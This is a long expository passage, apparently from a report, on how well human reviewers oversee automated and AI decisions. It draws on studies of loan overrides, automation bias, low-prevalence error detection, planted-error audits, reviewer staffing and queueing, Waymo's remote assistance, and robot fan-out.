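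Reviewers can also add information about a borrower's risk by changing a loan's interest rate. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) used data from 2007 to 2020 to study LendingClub, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. After an algorithm set borrowers' interest rates, LendingClub picked some of them at random for human verification. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those who went through verification ended up with significantly higher rates, and the increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

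Higher rates can cause defaults by making repayments harder to afford. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 funding shock to separate this effect from differences in borrowers' underlying risk, and concluded that reviewers had mainly recognised risks that the algorithm missed. They attribute this to people interpreting the same information differently. Verification may also turn up new facts, such as a document that doesn't support the stated income, so part of the reviewers' advantage may come from checking rather than better judgement. The reviewers may also have been overcautious. Charging a reliable borrower an unnecessary surcharge is a false alarm even though the loan goes ahead.

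### What makes an override go wrong

Chen and colleagues examined a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system replaced them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses, and the AI rejected too many applicants for the business to grow. The company hired new officers and gave them the final decision.

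The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer reads its report and holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who brought in the application. This is far more thorough than Fidelity's 12-second review. The officers also often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans they approved in 2024.

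On average, human reviewers' decisions earned slightly less profit than the AI's recommendations would have. The difference was about 0.5 percent of the loan amount, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000. The reviewers did better than the AI in 52 percent of cases, but the results varied widely. These figures cover only approved loans, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. They therefore omit the losses reviewers avoided by refusing bad borrowers whom the AI had recommended, and the profits they missed by turning away good ones.

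The researchers then looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse. They expressed each effect as a percentage of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the officers' contribution varied from loan to loan:

| Circumstance | How the researchers recognised it | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Information outside the model | Officers' comments on suppliers, family support, lawsuits or referrals | 3.2 to 12.7 percent higher |
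| Conflicts of interest and targets | Personal connections, lagging behind colleagues, or late on a Friday | 9.3 to 15.5 percent lower |
| Complex applications | Loans from other lenders, or an industry new to the officer | 10.0 to 20.5 percent lower |
| Fatigue | Peak hours, or the half hour before dinner | 3.6 to 5.5 percent lower |

Extra information helped more when officers overrode the AI's refusal than when they agreed with its approval. Complexity and fatigue also did more harm in overrides, perhaps because building a case against a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. These are correlations, so other differences between the loans may explain part of them. For instance, an officer may write more about a borrower who has already made a good impression.

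Conflicts of interest are a particular problem for supervision because they can look like expertise. An officer who knows a borrower personally may have valuable information, a reason to be lenient, or both. At this company, personal connections were associated with worse results, but referrals from existing clients or acquaintances were among the useful kinds of information. A written reason for each override would help a second reviewer distinguish valuable information from leniency.

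In July 2024, the company began giving loan quality more explicit weight in officers' evaluations by counting the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. Afterwards, officers' extra information added more value and most conflicts of interest did less damage, although pressure from lagging behind colleagues did not ease. Complexity and fatigue became more harmful, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the greater mental demands of the new policy. Officers who have to think harder about each case probably need fewer cases as well as better incentives.

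Judging officers only by their default rate would reward them for refusing every doubtful applicant. The company also counted how many loans they approved, so too much caution hurt an officer's results even though nobody could identify the good borrowers who were turned away. But an officer who is short of the approval target late on a Friday has a reason to approve the next applicant.

### Overrides and discrimination

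Replacing loan officers removes their prejudices from the decision, and a presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites earlier research as evidence that automated lending reduces discrimination. But racial disparities can persist if the model learned from past decisions or uses information that differs between groups. The JRC experiment doesn't show how well human reviewers would correct these disparities, since it tested gender and nationality but not race.

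Lenders can at least examine the overrides, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend. If officers approve 20 percent of the white applicants whom the model narrowly rejected, but only 10 percent of the Black applicants with the same scores, the lender can see the disparity before it knows who will repay. The officers may have had relevant information about individual applicants, so the lender would need to read their reasons. It could also compare default rates among the approved borrowers. If the Black borrowers defaulted less often, the officers may have been holding them to a stricter standard.

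## Why do trained reviewers approve errors?

Enforcement records and lending data show that qualified people approve bad decisions, but rarely show why. A Fidelity reviewer who approved an unsuitable customer may have trusted the software, stopped paying attention or hurried to meet the quota. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers know which decisions are wrong and can change one condition at a time. Most of these experiments come from aviation, medicine and airport security rather than finance.

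### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to miss problems and to follow wrong advice. Skitka measured both mistakes in a simulated flight, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

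Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. People can evidently know that a system makes mistakes and still not look for them. The students who made the most mistakes tended to feel they could leave responsibility for the instruments to the aid. Even so, the aid raised correct responses from about 84 in 100 to 89, because it was usually right. A firm that looked only at that total would have good reason to install the aid and would see no problem with how people used it.

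Students in a simulator have little at stake, but radiologists made similar mistakes in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

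| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice. The gap is measured against good advice rather than no advice, so it also includes any help the correct suggestions gave.

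*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* avoids that problem by comparing people's answers before and after they saw an AI's opinion of an X-ray. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. On those averages, an AI that was right in just over a quarter of cases would improve the group's overall accuracy. In a study of knee scans described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. A good system can therefore reduce the total number of errors while causing many of those that remain.

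*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is an exception, although no patient depended on those ratings.

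*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

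### Rare errors and falling vigilance

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even without an automated aid. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Improving software can therefore make its errors harder for reviewers to catch. If an update halves the number of harmful decisions in 10,000 from 200 to 100, but the reviewer's miss rate rises from 25 to 40 percent, the number of errors that get through falls only from 50 to 40.

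Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but rarity had no significant effect on their ability to distinguish targets from everything else. The drop in willingness was no smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport security officers, than among novices. Small studies reported the largest drops, so selective publication may exaggerate the average. The tasks were also visual searches, so the findings may not apply to work such as reading a loan file.

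Feedback after every case made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was no target, so people come to expect none. A bank that told its reviewers after each approval that the loan was sound might make them more willing to approve the next one.

Reviewers' attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Inattention is hard to distinguish from reluctance to object, because someone who stops looking and keeps answering "nothing there" will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, as a reluctant person would. The difference matters to an employer because breaks or shorter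 shifts might help an inattentive reviewer but do little for a reluctant one.

Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that the risk is greatest with models that are nearly always right. He doubts that anyone can stay alert for a mistake that occurs once in a million cases.

### Loss of skill

Supervisors may also become worse at the work they supervise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay able to oversee a system by practising the task it has taken over. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, for instance, may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. Better AI would then lead to weaker oversight, because the supervisor would get less practice.

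Colonoscopy can test this argument because doctors can search for growths with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI in other examinations. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found at least one sizeable polyp in 31.9 percent of examinations before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. After adjusting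 for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group, so the trial also showed no lasting improvement.

The trial included only 13 doctors, and three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also used AI for months rather than years, so the trial can't rule out a slower decline. A participant in the interview study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI", but people may misjudge their own skills. The evidence for skill loss is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

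### Incentives to approve

Reviewers often have to do extra work when they object, and even a small amount can discourage them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Requiring some of them to supply a correction when they flagged an error made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

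Many approval systems may have the same imbalance. If refusing a loan requires a written explanation and approving it takes one click, approving is easier. Written reasons help a firm judge overrides, so it could keep requiring them and also ask for them on a random sample of approvals.

Objecting can be risky for the reviewer too. The EDPS notes that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Managers can also see delays immediately. Victoria University of Wellington's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026) reports that companies now expect some tasks to take hours instead of days or weeks, which turns the reviewer into a bottleneck. Thorough checking can be slow. Hall gave the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

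When the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 bankers which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements, 34 percent chose automation bias and 27 percent chose misaligned incentives. The two are related. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, told American Banker that people with an incentive to hurry will probably defer to the AI.

Rewarding reviewers for catching rare errors may work better than a general bonus. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But rarity affected performance more than reward did.

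### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's ability to recognise harmful decisions from their readiness to object. Their measure of ability, called sensitivity, is

**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

where z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who stops harmful and sound decisions equally often has a d′ of zero, however many they stop. The formula assumes that cases vary in how suspicious they look, and that this variation follows a normal curve of the same width for harmful and sound decisions.

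The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI's work, gives the standard measure:

**c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]**

A higher c means a more reluctant reviewer.

Take 10,000 decisions, of which 1 percent are wrong, and a reviewer with a detection rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The reviewer catches 60 errors, misses 40 and stops 495 of the 9,900 sound decisions. Their d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The table compares this reviewer with three others:

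| Reviewer | d′ | Errors caught, out of 100 | Sound decisions stopped, out of 9,900 | Share of all decisions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 60 | 495 | 94% |
| More reluctant to object | 1.9 | 33 | 99 | 99% |
| Readier to object | 1.9 | 80 | About 1,440 | 85% |
| Better at telling cases apart | 3.0 | 91 | 495 | 94% |

The first three reviewers are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds. Only the fourth catches more errors than the original reviewer without stopping more sound decisions.

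Of the original reviewer's 555 objections, 89 percent are mistaken, mostly because errors are so rare. Even the reviewer with a d′ of 3.0 is mistaken in 84 percent of objections. Colleagues who have to investigate and usually find nothing wrong may start to treat the reviewer as a nuisance. The reviewer can avoid complaints by objecting less. At the reluctant reviewer's threshold, the share of mistaken objections falls to 75 percent, but the number of errors that get through rises from 40 to 67.

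Whether 495 mistaken objections are too many depends on what they cost. If each takes five minutes to resolve, they use about 41 hours of work, which would be cheap if the 60 errors were ruinous trades and expensive if they were typing mistakes. In theory, a reviewer should object when the evidence is more than k times as likely to come from a harmful decision as from a sound one, where

**k = (sound decisions ÷ harmful decisions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)**

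If there are 99 sound decisions for every harmful one, the original reviewer's threshold is best when a missed error is about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, while the reluctant reviewer's is best when it is only about seven times as bad.

Pressure shifts a reviewer's threshold for flagging errors because it changes how missed errors and false alarms affect the reviewer. A false alarm takes up the reviewer's time and annoys colleagues the same day, while a missed error harms the firm or its clients, perhaps months later, and may never be traced to the person who approved it. A reviewer can respond rationally to these consequences and still set a threshold that is bad for the firm.

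Time pressure could also reduce sensitivity, because the reviewer looks at less evidence. But studies have found conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examined the bias among pathologists.

Training makes reviewers better at telling errors from sound decisions only if it helps them see or interpret something they would otherwise have missed. Telling them to be more careful may just make them object more often, so that they catch more errors but also stop more sound decisions. Training also cannot supply missing information, such as the debts that an Ontario adviser's questionnaire left out.

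### Training, explanations and accountability

Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students, who flew the same simulator alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must verify all of the aid's output, and some were told this and also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Those with the usual instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Teaching people about the bias reduced this to 2.59, while the instruction to verify alone made no significant difference.

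None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. A person can check a wrong instruction, but when no instruction appears, nothing prompts them to look. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive had no effect on either kind of mistake, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second approver in a bank has other work.

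Explanations of the AI's reasoning have not reliably helped reviewers catch its errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites an experiment in which a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and explanations did not fully restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of experience with it. The researcher also cites successes, including child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistakes, and recommends randomised trials of oversight for each high-risk use.

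More detailed information may help reviewers more than an explanation. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which people relied less blindly on an AI when it rated candidates on several factors instead of giving a single score. Emphasising that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. This should caution regulators who expect personal accountability to improve attention, although being told in an experiment that you are responsible is much milder than risking your licence.

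Expertise partly protects reviewers against wrong advice. Besides the mammogram results, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior trainees in breast imaging resisted an LLM's wrong estimates much better than junior ones. That study had only about 20 trainees and used written cases instead of real images. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, however, expertise made no detectable difference to the effect of rarity. Experienced supervisors may be good at rejecting a bad recommendation they have examined, but as likely as anyone to expect the next case to be fine.

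Attitudes may also matter. In the emissions experiment, people's views of AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting everything. But scepticism can lead people to reject good advice. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. The bankers in the JRC experiment lost money by ignoring mostly useful recommendations. A firm that selected the most suspicious reviewers would need to monitor how often they rejected correct advice.

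### What seeded errors can reveal

The example with 10,000 decisions shows that an approval rate is little help in detecting rubber-stamping. A perfect reviewer and the reluctant reviewer who misses two-thirds of the errors would both approve 99 percent of the decisions. Someone who refused 1 percent at random would have the same approval rate and catch about one error in 100.

A firm could tell these people apart by seeding each person's queue with 50 known errors. The perfect reviewer would stop all 50, the reluctant one about 17, and the random one probably none or one. If a reviewer approved a seeded error, the firm would have to withdraw that decision before it took effect.

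*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding correct but surprising items, so that the test also records false alarms. For small samples, it suggests adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, because z(100%) is infinite. A score of 10 out of 10 then counts as 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent. Small samples still leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 73 percent.

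Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

Airports have far more experience with seeding. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the fictional threats inserted into X-ray images. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

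But screeners may score well partly because the fake threats are unrealistic. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic, either because the threat looked wrong in the picture or because no attacker would have put it there. The figure was 65 percent for threats among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats in bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent, which is hard to reconcile with an 88 percent success rate, though the figures come from different tests. A bank that planted only obvious mistakes, such as a borrower aged 200, would also get inflated scores.

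Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it, because it makes errors seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained one. Adding displays with known targets, and giving feedback on them, raised detection in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed at about 2 percent or less. The students also took slightly longer to decide that there was no target, which suggests they searched more thoroughly.

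In a later experiment, the students had to find either a T or an O. The improvement was larger for whichever letter was seeded more often. Seeding a reviewer's queue with wrong incomes might therefore teach them to look for wrong incomes but barely improve their chance of noticing a forged document.

Chen and Howe (2016) obtained a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which compared two uses of the same amount of reviewing time. Either two people checked every image and a third resolved disagreements, or one person checked each image along with many seeded targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, seeding increased both detection and false alarms. Reviewers' ability to distinguish targets from non-targets stayed about the same, so seeding had mainly lowered their threshold for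 objecting. That may still help a firm whose reviewers have become too reluctant to object, but the firm will have to handle the extra false alarms. The experiment was small, with seven pairs of initial reviewers in each version.

Leigh Coney, a consultant interviewed by American Banker, recommends that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers notice, and share the anonymous results with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. This only works if someone collects the results. The GAO, which audits the US government, reported in 2016 that some American airports had not sent their test results to the national database every year, as policy required, partly because their software was incompatible with it.

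## How many automated decisions can one person supervise?

Reviewers need time to examine a case, and the time they get depends on how many cases arrive and how many people share them. A firm can therefore estimate how many reviewers it needs before it hires anyone:

**Reviewers needed = decisions per hour × hours per proper review ÷ target utilisation**

Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each ask for approval 12 times an hour, and a proper review takes one minute. The 1,200 requests each hour would require 20 hours of work, enough to keep 20 people reviewing without a pause. If reviewers spend 80 percent of their working time on reviews, the company needs 25 of them, or one for every four agents.

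Twelve requests an hour is a reasonable assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds completes ten steps in five minutes, so stopping for a person after every ten steps would produce about twelve requests an hour.

The 25 reviewers also have to be working at the same time. If the agents run day and night, that takes 4,200 hours of work a week, or 105 employees at 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. The company would have more reviewers than agents. This could still be profitable if each agent did the work of several people, but it gives the company a strong reason to shorten the reviews. With the 12 seconds that Fidelity's quota allowed for a first electronic review, the formula gives five reviewers instead of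 25.

The result is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of how long a proper review takes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests estimating this from a firm's own records. For each type of task, the firm plots reviewers' daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then keeps the workload below the point where errors start to rise. Many missed errors never reach the records, so the paper also recommends regular audits with deliberately planted errors.

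### How long requests wait

A reviewer who is busy all the time has no chance to catch up after a busy spell. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. The mean time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's decision is then

**Mean time = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)**

For a reviewer who can complete 20 reviews an hour, this gives:

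| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |

In every row, the review itself takes three minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Going from 18 to 19 requests an hour adds less than 6 percent to the workload but doubles the delay. At 20 requests an hour, the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing.

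Sharing a queue shortens the wait. If two such reviewers each receive 18 requests an hour, a request takes 30 minutes on average with separate queues but about 16 minutes with a shared one. If any of the 25 reviewers in the first example could take any request, and the requests were independent, an agent would wait less than three seconds on average for a review to begin.

A large team can therefore be very busy without long queues, but its members may still do worse work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. To keep its reviewers at 70 percent, the company with 100 agents would need 29 of them.

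### When many requests arrive at once

Agents that use the same model and tools do not fail independently. If a shared database stops working and all 100 agents ask for help at once, 25 reviewers need four minutes to answer them at a minute each. If the fault is unfamiliar and each review takes ten minutes, the last agents wait 40 minutes. Grouping related requests can save a lot of time. The 284 alerts that reached Citigroup's short-staffed desk all came from a single trader, but reviewing them separately at a minute each would have taken one person almost five hours.

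Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some lights had failed by noon and that its cars had no notable problems with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

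According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A queue that treats every request as independent would not prioritize those cars.

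Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo described changes to both its operations and its software. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, which reduces the workload without adding staff but also removes some human checks.

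A firm can also limit the harm from slow answers by deciding what the machine does while it waits. Aurora (2026) and six other self-driving companies described how they use remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote specialist responds. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and may bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. An AI agent can often pause just as safely, but not partway through some tasks, such as when it has sold half of a customer's shares and is waiting for permission to buy the replacement.

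### How many machines one operator can handle

Robotics researchers have a measure for the number of machines one person can operate at once, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time. In its simplest form,

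**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

An agent that works for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of five. This matches the earlier result that 100 agents would keep 20 reviewers fully occupied.

Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and telling it. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, and that it takes longer as the number of robots grows. The formula can therefore overestimate fan-out if a researcher times an operator with one robot and applies the result to ten.

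Neglect time can also be misleading. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to run into a problem, so its neglect time rises even though it accomplishes less. Similarly, a company could make its agents look easier to supervise by having them ask for approval less often, without making them more reliable.

Researchers can also measure fan-out by adding robots until another one no longer helps a person accomplish more. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit began to level off at about eight robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches. Fan-out also depends on the robot's ability. In a simulated search and rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not.

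The original formula assumes that the operator attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time it spends waiting:

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If the agent in the example waits one minute each time, its fan-out falls from five to three, and 100 agents need 34 reviewers.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated military drones. Once operators turned to a drone with a problem, they took 81.5 seconds on average to give it a solution. Drones waited 35 seconds while the operator finished with another one. When the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention, the average delay was 263.7 seconds. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that assisted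 the operator.

The smallest reduction, 36 percent, came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and operators became so absorbed in improving it that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a larger experiment, with 74 participants. The busier the operators were, the longer vehicles waited because of the operators' inefficient attention. Since waiting time varies with workload, a firm cannot measure it once and use that value in the formula every time.

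*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also points out that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots a person handles in practice. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

The long unnoticed delays are especially relevant to agents that proceed unless somebody stops them. A supervisor can see a request for approval in a queue, but may take much longer to notice an agent that has misunderstood its task and carries on without asking.

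### Staffing ratios in practice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 human remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, ten times the ratio in the example with AI agents.

However, Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the cars, such as whether a road is passable, rather than watching the cars. After answering, they return to a common pool. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a contact typically lasts only seconds and that the car resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives. The car can also reject the advice. Trips may be a better measure than vehicles, since some of the 3,000 vehicles are presumably parked or charging at any time. At 400,000 trips a week, each person on duty covers about 34 trips an hour.

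None of this shows how busy the staff are, because Waymo does not disclose how many requests they receive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote employee gave it incorrect information. The car was supposed to be able to refuse bad advice, so the person and the software each missed the other's mistake.

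Goldman Sachs estimates that robotaxi companies have about six vehicles for each remote worker and could have 26 by 2035 (Wong, *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*). The current estimate may be so far below Waymo's 43 because the two figures count different things. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 294 employees working 40 hours a week, which would give Waymo about ten vehicles per employee. Comparing staffing ratios therefore requires knowing whether each one counts all employees or only those on duty.

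Comparable figures in finance are scarce, and even the Ontario regulator that found too few representatives at some online advisers had no set ratio to apply. Fidelity's quotas and the Chinese small-business lender's online meetings at least give an idea of the pace of individual reviews:

| Setting | Ratio or pace | What the person does | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rescue robots | 1.7 to 2.3 robots per person | Guides robots that need instructions | Experiment |
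| Simulated search robots | About 8 robots per person | Assigns goals to robots | Experiment |
| Waymo | About 43 vehicles per person on duty | Answers questions from cars | Calculated from company statements |
| Robotaxi industry | 6 vehicles per remote worker | Supports vehicles remotely | Goldman Sachs estimate |
| Options applications at Fidelity | 300 an hour | Checks a form that software has screened | Employer's quota |
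| Loans at the Chinese lender | About 2 an hour | Reads the AI's report, meets the applicant and decides | Typical length of a meeting |

In eight hours without a break, the Fidelity reviewer would get through 2,400 applications and the loan officer 16. The number of applications per reviewer is informative only if we also know what the reviewer is supposed to find out.

### When cases differ in difficulty

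A ratio based on an average case can fail even if the average is correct. In the example with 100 agents, suppose 90 percent of requests still take one minute, but the other 10 percent take 15. The average rises to 2.4 minutes, and the company needs 60 reviewers instead of 25. A manager who had timed only routine requests would be 35 reviewers short.

Uneven cases also lengthen the queue when the average stays the same. For a single reviewer, with requests arriving at random, the mean wait before a review starts is

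**Mean wait = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))**

where λ is the number of requests per minute, ρ is the utilisation and E[S²] is the average of the squared review times. Squaring gives long reviews a disproportionate influence. A reviewer who receives 18 requests an hour and spends exactly three minutes on each has a mean wait of 13.5 minutes. If nine out of ten reviews take one minute and the tenth takes 21, the average review is still three minutes and the reviewer is just as busy, but the mean wait is 67.5 minutes. Every simple request risks getting stuck behind a difficult one.

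A reviewer under pressure can shorten this queue by rushing the 21-minute cases, which are probably the ones that most need care. A firm that measured only average review time might not notice, because a few rushed cases among hundreds barely change the average. Sending difficult cases to a separate group of reviewers helps if someone can recognise those cases quickly.

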